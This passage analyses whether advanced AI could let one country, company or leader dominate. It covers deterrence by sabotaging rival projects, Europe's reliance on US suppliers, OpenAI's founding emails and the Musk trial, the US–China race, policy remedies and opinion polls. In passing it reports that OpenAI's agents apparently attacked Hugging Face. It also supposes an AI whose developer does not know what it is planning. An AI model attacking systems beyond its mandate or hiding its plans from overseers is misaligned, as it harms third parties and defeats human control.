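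A country that claimed most of the solar system while temporarily ahead in technology could keep its advantage permanently, even after others caught up, because only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. This assumes that the engineering is feasible soon enough. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that such predictions often rest on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build.

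Forethought also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines able to build copies of themselves. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital, so the company's capital would have to double nine times to overtake it (2⁹ = 512). If a rival would catch up in AI after nine months, each doubling could take no more than a month. Forethought originally estimated that each doubling would take about a year just after human-level AI, or nine years in all. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, but still considers it unlikely that a company would overtake the rest of the world, partly because a government would have strong reason to intervene.

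### How far slow adoption limits the leader

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change economies over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: researchers invent new AI methods, companies build products with them, and organisations adopt those products by changing how they work. A model can improve in months, while a hospital takes years to decide how to use it safely. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors.

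If this is right, 30% growth is very unlikely even in the country with the best AI. To reach that rate, the country's builders, power companies and hospitals would all have to change very quickly, and its rivals could copy the technology in the meantime.

But an operator who wants power may not need the whole economy to adopt AI. A developer can use a model in its own research as soon as training ends. An army can use one to plan operations or break into computers while civilian offices are still debating whether to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't claim to have settled whether an operator could gain power this way.

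These users face limits too. If AI did half the work of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. Weapons also need factories and tests. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea of outgrowing the world, a moderate one to a lead in weapons, and a weaker one to a sudden lead in software.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

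A country with far better AI would still have to consider its rivals' nuclear weapons. If a rival launched 200 warheads and the country's defences had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). The country could instead try to destroy or disable the weapons before launch, but it would have to find submarines and mobile launchers all at once, without being able to practise on the real targets.

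Advanced AI might eventually make control of a region or the world possible. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions for any such plan, including what materials it needs, how long the operator must control the AI, and what could counter it. A cyberattack on a rival's command system needs little more than computers, so a small group might manage it in a short time. A missile shield takes years to build in plain view, giving the rival time to build more missiles.

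Growing faster than other countries is not an act of war, but a nuclear state that expected to end up with 1% of world output might threaten war while its threats were still credible. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would respond to the economic route with force.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals would act even earlier. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly corrupting its training and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Since every major power could do this, each would have reason not to make the bid. They also propose measures to keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance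 how states would escalate.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but the step that makes an AI project decisive might be a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. A government may therefore wait too long for proof, or act on suspicion and attack an ordinary commercial data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

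Sabotage also gives a rival only limited time to catch up. In the earlier example, the leader was 16 times ahead after a year. If an attack stopped its progress for six months while the rival kept doubling every four months, the ratio would fall to about 5.7. The rival would still be behind and would have to attack again, probably against better defences.

Even so, imperfect deterrence can discourage a government. A modest chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars, or of starting a war, might be enough. Deterrence would work best against a large, visible project, and worst against a fast advance in software or an AI system whose developer didn't know what it was planning.

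### Europe's dependence on foreign AI

A foreign AI supplier, or its government, has some control over a European country if threatening to cut off service is enough to change that country's decisions. Europe relies on the United States for much of what AI services need. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 was developed in the United States. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. Nvidia, the main chip supplier, is also American. American policy encourages this reliance, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the aim as "global dominance through technology exports".

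Two events in 2025 showed how access could become political. In January the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have given ten members of the European Union nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and set limits for the other seventeen. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, days before companies had to comply. That same month, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The first case concerned a government's power to ration chips among allies, and the second concerned a foreign law reaching a European institution through its software, though neither cut off a whole country from AI.

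A supplier can also withhold its best model without any government telling it to. European organisations that Anthropic had not chosen as partners had to wait for Claude Mythos, whatever they were willing to pay.

How much a cut-off would hurt depends on what was cut. Access to a model over the internet could end the same day. Cloud customers could lose their data and software as well as their AI, and moving a ministry to another provider might take years. Chips already in Europe would keep working, so a ban on new ones would hurt more gradually, as models outgrew the old hardware.

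Open-weight models are the quickest alternative. AISI notes that users can run them privately and that the provider can't change or withdraw them. Given the lags measured in 2026, a country that lost access to the best American models could switch to open-weight ones roughly four to seven months behind. That lag would be an inconvenience for drafting letters or checking tax returns, but it could be much worse in a cyberwar. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which might also worry a European government, although France's Mistral publishes some too.

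Building more computing capacity at home takes longer. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, backed by a €20 billion fund. These would put more computers under European control but would probably still use American chips. US chip restrictions have slowed Chinese developers by months without putting them under American control, which suggests what other regions with their own developers could expect if those chips ran short. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has reportedly delayed its models because of tighter US rules on rented chips, while DeepSeek is moving to chips from China's Huawei.

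Europe can also retaliate. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and American cloud companies earn a lot from European customers. Local courts have authority over those companies' data centres in Europe, and local police could reach them in an emergency. Using a cut-off even once would also give every other customer a reason to leave. The threat of a cut-off is therefore more useful for winning a particular dispute, such as one over a tax or trade rule, than for governing a continent against its will.

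A smaller country that had no company like ASML and rented all its AI from one supplier would be in a weaker position. A foreign government might repeatedly get its way there without using military force. Each country in a region could separately end up in that position by signing contracts that seemed harmless at the time.

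## Do these fears spread AI power or concentrate it?

A country worried about depending on a foreign supplier can build its own AI, and a company worried about a rival's lead can try to overtake that rival. Both responses add a competitor, so they spread power. But a government can use the same worries to justify merging its AI projects, and a founder can use them to justify keeping control of a company. The history of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, includes both kinds of response.

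### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024. His lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public, and *OpenAI email archives* collects them along with others that OpenAI published. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

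A month later Altman proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. His proposed governance was much less distributed. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would run it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Those five would decide whenever it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, and Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

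The founders also expected to become less open. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research could make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly agreed. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, open research would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued in a draft answer for the magazine *Wired* that many AI agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That works only if other people have comparable AI, which is harder to achieve once the leading laboratories stop publishing.

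Fear of DeepMind also made competing more expensive. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first researchers, the founders raised each salary by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk urged Brockman to pay newcomers more as well. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

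### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. In July, when OpenAI had 600 of the chips used for training, Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had set out to prevent one laboratory from getting too far ahead, but it was now planning to get far ahead itself. Sutskever listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things it needed to build safe AGI, which it might get through exclusive access to a start-up's chips.

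The founders needed investors to pay for hardware on that scale, so they negotiated over creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own most of it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first proposed taking 90% of the shares, according to Japan Today's *Musk 'wanted 90%' of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*. Musk's own emails are more moderate. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and that he would have a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

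On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, "could create an AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

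OpenAI (2024) published this email in a blog post while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. It chose which messages to include, so the post is one side's account. The email is also a court exhibit. A reader who compared the two versions found a small difference in one sentence, but the passage about dictatorship is the same in both.

At the trial in spring 2026, Altman described a "hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and died (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). By Altman's account, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it on to his children. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they believed no single person should control AGI. Musk used the same argument against Altman, telling the court that having an untrustworthy person in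 charge of AI would be a very big danger for the whole world (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*). Former board members and executives also testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight.

The court didn't settle which of them was right. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal and complained that neither judge nor jury had ruled on the merits (post quoted in CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The record therefore contains useful documents and testimony from people with a stake in the case, but no finding on which of them sought dominance.

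### How far fear created the rivals

Altman's email of May 2015 is weaker evidence of sincere fear than it seems, because he was asking for money or other support from Musk, who was rich, had already warned in public about AI, and took this danger seriously. Musk's behaviour is better evidence. He gave $38 million to a nonprofit that could not pay him a return, and he kept bringing up DeepMind in private messages about salaries and hardware, where he had nobody to impress. Fear that one company would control AI very probably led Musk to become OpenAI's first large donor and influenced the organisation's choice to start as a nonprofit.

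Fear of dictatorship explains much less about why Google has rivals at all. By Sutskever's figures, Facebook had about thirty times as many training chips as OpenAI in 2017, and it had reasons to want better AI without fearing a dictatorship. Some well-funded competitor would probably have emerged without Musk, though perhaps later and without a nonprofit in charge. It is less clear whether the fear explains xAI. Musk founded the company after failing to get control of OpenAI, and in February 2025 xAI led a group that offered to buy OpenAI. Those actions are equally consistent with wanting to counterbalance OpenAI and wanting to own the leading laboratory.

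OpenAI did spread power among developers, but it needed more money than most organisations could supply. In December 2018 Musk told the founders that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately or they should forget it. Microsoft's initial investment of $13 billion gave one of the world's largest companies a big stake in a competitor meant to counter concentration. Only people who have or can raise that much money can counter concentration this way.

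### Fear of another country's lead

China first came up in the emails on 21 July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed three steps: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project" at an unknown date. The founders had moved towards a nonprofit that would share its work because they feared Google, but fear of China led them towards secrecy, private capital and the state.

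The plan in that article came from China's State Council, which described AI as a new focus of international competition, pointed to the strategies of other developed countries, and set a goal for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials then pointed to China's ambitions in the same way. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research by 2026 and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

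In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. It cited concerns narrower than world domination, saying that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 brought government and laboratories closer together. It directed national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster to avoid losing ground to competitors, and made a government institute the developers' main contact for testing new models. The following month another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first.

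The aim had changed by January 2025, when Donald Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That goes beyond the balance of power that would be enough for a country that only feared domination. China's government, by contrast, published a governance initiative in October 2023 that opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Both governments thus justify more AI at home by pointing to the other's power, though China publicly argues for wider access and America for its own leadership.

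The two countries have nonetheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for discussing AI incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue will meet by November.

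A channel of this kind could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either government to build less. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* notes that only weeks earlier Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country would keep its dominance over China. As of the end of September, the channel had no announced starting date, and nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

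### Testing the claim of a self-fulfilling race

Critics of these policies say the race is self-fulfilling because each side speeds up only out of fear of the other, which gives the other a reason to speed up too. Whether they are right depends on whether each side would still speed up without that fear.

Suppose each of two countries can develop AI slowly or race, and the numbers below show how much one of them values each outcome.

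| This country's choice | The rival goes slowly | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it mainly fears domination | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if it mainly wants to win | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival goes slowly. Going slowly is worth 3*p* on average. For a fearful country, racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so it should go slowly whenever *p* is above one half. For an ambitious country, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*. Two fearful countries can therefore avoid a race if they can prove to each other that they are holding back. Reassurance would not stop an ambitious country, which would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

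The best evidence is therefore what people do when the threat recedes. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, Altman's own comparison. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but the project carried on. OpenAI likewise didn't slow down when it caught up with Google. In December 2018, Musk put its chance of staying relevant beside Google at 0%. In a December 2024 post, the company called itself the leading AI research laboratory and argued that the United States had to remain the global leader.

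This makes it doubtful that fear of Google was still driving OpenAI, but leads in AI are short, so a company in front can reasonably worry about the next rival. The emails also contain direct evidence of a financial motive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't resisted Musk's demand for control sooner. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion by the time of the trial.

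A second sign of fear is a willingness to lose money. Export controls reduce American chip companies' sales, so a wish to protect those companies' profits can't explain the controls. Ordinary military rivalry can explain them, because governments have long refused to sell useful equipment to possible enemies, even when they didn't expect anyone to take over the world. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. A government that saw Chinese AI as a threat to its survival probably wouldn't agree to that. But the decision isn't conclusive, because supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology.

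The race is self-fulfilling only if China is also reacting to the United States. China published its plan to lead in AI five years before the American chip controls, so the controls can't have created its ambition. But they gave Chinese developers a reason to use Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's. To that extent, a policy meant to preserve American control over the supply of vital chips has encouraged China to become less dependent on that supply.

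Fear of domination influenced a few decisions, especially how OpenAI began. Profit and ordinary rivalry are enough to explain most of the acceleration since then. Internal papers from both governments would be better evidence of their motives than speeches, because a leader who wants money for AI has good reason to exaggerate the threat from abroad.

### Who would gain from each remedy

People who agree that concentrated power is dangerous recommend very different remedies, and each would give somebody more power than they have now.

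| Remedy | Who would gain power | Who would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | The government in charge, and whoever directs the project | Private developers and other countries |
| An international laboratory | Its member governments and its managers | Governments acting alone and private developers |
| Licensing | The regulator, and developers big enough to qualify | Small developers and unlicensed users |
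| Antitrust | Smaller competitors, competition authorities and courts | The largest companies |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with the computers to run the model | Developers of closed models, and regulators |
| Limits on government use | Courts, legislators and citizens | Police, armed forces and heads of government |

**One national project.** A single project would end the race between domestic companies and make theft harder. It could also stop at a dangerous point without losing customers to a competitor, and voters could hold it responsible, at least in a democracy. But whoever captured the project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI, as in Forethought's story of Nathan Reeves. Other countries would have good reason to see it as a bid for dominance and start their own projects. This remedy concentrates power the most, and it makes sense only to someone who thinks theft,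 accidents or a foreign victory are more dangerous than the government itself.

Some researchers would like several countries to share a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) explain that member states would fund it jointly and that it could operate the most advanced systems. If every member had access to the same AI, none would need to race for it. However, a successful laboratory might have no outside competitor anywhere, so Bostrom's objection to a singleton would apply, and the country that housed the computers might be tempted to seize them. An inspectorate would be less dangerous, because inspectors could report a violation but wouldn't have a powerful AI of their own. Sargent and colleagues describe one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would keep a register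 of approved operators and visit training sites. It could do little, though, if the United States or China refused to let inspectors in.

**Licensing.** A regulator that licenses the most capable systems can refuse a reckless operator before any harm occurs, whereas a court usually acts afterwards. But the cost of qualifying favours large companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and half of revenue for a start-up with $20 million. A government could also refuse licences to companies that criticise it. Licensing therefore needs clear criteria and a right of appeal to stop officials and established companies from using it to protect each other.

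**Antitrust** enforcement can break up a dominant company or stop it from buying competitors, which limits private power directly without giving any official control over AI. Courts already know how to do this, but their slowness is a serious weakness when it comes to AI. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. The leading AI model changed many times in those five years. More competitors may also speed up the race to build AI, and competition authorities have no power over foreign governments.

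**Open-weight release.** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has made the best-known case for open models. In October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused the heads of rival laboratories of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever owns the assistants would influence what everyone knows and believes. He thinks a democracy will need many assistants, with different languages and values, for the same reason it needs many newspapers. Small groups can't afford to train a large model from scratch, but they can adapt one that others have published.

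LeCun's argument holds up well against the fear that one supplier will control information or cut off its customers, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already copied. Meta was publishing its models at the time and stood to gain from weaker rules, which is a reason to check his account of his rivals' motives but doesn't refute the argument. The main objection, which Sutskever accepted in 2016, is that publishing also helps dangerous people, especially those with a lot of hardware. Openness spreads power fairly safely if defenders can use the same model to stop attacks, but it becomes much riskier if an attack, such as the release of an engineered virus, is far easier than the defence. The risk could differ for each capability, so a developer might reasonably publish one model and withhold the next.

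**Limits on government use.** A legislature could require a warrant before police use AI to search citizens' records, or a human decision before a weapon kills. Such rules apply to the government, which already has soldiers, prisons and the power to tax, and therefore to an elected leader, the most plausible plotter. They also leave companies and researchers free to develop AI. Opponents argue that a rival state would ignore similar rules and gain an advantage in war. The rules also work only if the government obeys them, and a leader with a loyal legislature could repeal them.

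Some of these remedies exclude others. A regulator can't license the users of a model that anyone can download, and a competition authority has nothing to break up if the state has merged every developer into one project. The choice depends largely on what people fear most. Antitrust and open models suit people who worry about companies, and limits on government use suit people who worry about the state. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might prefer a few closely supervised developers, which would alarm both other groups.

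### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, spent most of 2026 disputing who should set such limits. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

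When negotiations failed in February 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Because the government relied on two legal provisions, Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

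In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

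ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might change the model to stop it performing national security work that the contract allowed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law applied to the company's actions regardless of its motives. It also said it did not dispute the conclusions of the San Francisco case. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva quotes her view that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

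Each side presented itself as a check on the other's power. The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and that a private company is making defence policy if it can forbid lawful uses of a tool the army depends on. Katsas's worry is also a version of the fear of secret loyalties, since a military that relies on one model has to trust whoever trains it. But an army can plan around a limit it knows about, and the point of Henderson's dissent is that Anthropic's restrictions were not secret.

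The company argues that "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit when the law is old or the government interprets it generously. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when no agency could afford to have people read everyone's records, and AI could remove that obstacle without any change in the law. Coups have often failed because soldiers refused to take part, and once machines replace the soldiers, a supplier's refusal might help stop a coup.

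How well either check works depends on the number of suppliers. If several companies sell comparable AI, the Pentagon can replace one that refuses, and Anthropic's limits apply only to its own AI. If one company were far ahead, its refusal would constrain the government too, but the company would then have a veto over national defence. The appeals court's ruling makes refusing riskier, because a supplier could lose sales to defence contractors as well as its own contract. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from supplying the rest of the federal government, and Anthropic is considering a further appeal. Whoever wins, a statute would be a better way than a contract to settle whether a state may watch its own citizens with AI, because elected legislators would decide and the rules would apply to every supplier.

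### Whom Americans would trust to run it

Sargent and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the country. Most respondents saw AI partly as a contest between countries. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. An even larger share, 78%, gave 6 or more to the importance of having a responsible body monitor the most capable systems.

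The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. Among those who named an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Many Americans who want their country to lead therefore don't want its government or its companies to run advanced AI alone.

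In the researchers' statistical model, people who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose each of the institutions, including a multinational partnership, over "none of the above". They may have been imagining an American-led alliance, since the question didn't say which countries would belong.

People more concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern multiplied the odds by about 1.14, so someone who rated their concern at 10 had about twice the odds of an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5. For private firms the figure was about 1.7 times, and for the two partnerships there was no clear effect. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, with nearly three times the odds at a rating of 10 as at a rating of 5. The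 link between concern about China and support for the US government fits the pattern in OpenAI's emails, where fear of a foreign rival led towards national institutions. But a survey taken once can't show that the fear came first, and people who already trust their government may be more willing to believe its warnings about China.

The most common single answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, which is plausible because few people have thought about who should operate such systems. But it could equally mean distrust. The survey had no separate "don't know" option, so people who had considered and rejected every institution on the list would have given the same answer as people who had never thought about it. Pew found low confidence in both companies and the government, which makes distrust a serious possibility.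 Offering both "I don't know" and "I wouldn't trust any of these" would separate the two groups. The difference matters when designing a remedy, because people with no opinion might accept a new institution once they had heard about it, while people who distrust all of the listed ones would first need to see how they could remove whoever ran it.

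## Does public fear change AI policy?

The claim that public fear changes AI policy could mean that fear makes people want stricter rules, that legislators act on what those people want, or that the resulting law reduces the danger they feared. Each can happen without the next. For example, voters can demand rules that no legislature passes, and a legislature can respond to a fear of rule by machines with a law about children's chatbots, which doesn't address that danger.

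### What people want from government

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the security incidents of summer 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The centre asked again between 16 June and 19 July, and its full list of answers, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that 68% answered "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −2 to +7 points, so opinion may not have changed. The second survey ended the day before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so that discovery can't explain the demand for regulation.

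People who fear AI are more likely to want regulation. In the first survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country thought the government had done too little. But so did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect, so fear isn't the only reason people want regulation. Between the two surveys, the share who expected a negative effect fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. There is therefore no sign in these figures that growing fear was increasing the demand for rules.

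Later polls asked about the pace of development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. Asked which mattered more, 73% of respondents chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

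An October AP-NORC poll found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Of these aims, human control relates most closely to the fear of domination, but it covers only an AI takeover, not a dictator whose AI obeys him. None of these questions was about whether the government should stop a company or a ruler from gaining too much power through AI. The polls therefore show broad support for regulation, but not for any particular way of limiting power.

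### What frightening messages do

Critics argue that talk about extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines. The other participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI.

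The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third, larger experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

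Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so their experiments can show that the headlines caused people to take existential risk somewhat more seriously. Nobody knows whether this quarter-point increase lasts beyond the survey. In the second experiment, they also asked about support for AI policies, but the article's main results cover only the risk ratings. It therefore remains unclear whether the increase in fear makes anyone want a different law.

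*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points to another gap: institutions might be distracted even if individuals aren't. A citizen can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a regulator with ten AI specialists has to decide which problem they work on.

### Whether legislators respond

The best experiment on legislators measured their attention. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested emails about AI that a think tank sent to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and those sent to a control group gave only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

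Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control group and stories increased it by 34%, so the two worked about equally well. These are relative increases, so if 100 out of every 1,000 control offices had responded, 134 out of every 1,000 offices sent a story would have. Emails about ethics worked as well as those about economic competition. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

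*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives two examples of the stories. One was about competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. The second is about state power over one man, which is at least related to the fear of domination. Because the experiment used random assignment, it shows that such stories caused legislators to pay attention. But clicks don't show how legislators would vote, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, when few legislators had heard much about AI.

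Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for public influence on Congress by comparing 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. In weeks when the number of public messages was one standard deviation higher, Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than its weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. The relationship in the other direction, from Congress to the public, was much weaker, at about 2%.

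Twitter messages from the public about innovation predicted messages from members of Congress on the same subject, but there was no statistically significant link for ethics or international competition. Ethics still rose from almost none of the members' AI messages to about half, while its share of public messages grew only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public on Twitter seems to have prompted members to discuss ethics more.

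Schiff warns against treating these links as causal, because the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same events. People who post about AI on Twitter also differ from the voters a legislator has to please. His study shows that public and congressional attention moved together, and the timing makes it more plausible that the public influenced Congress than the reverse.

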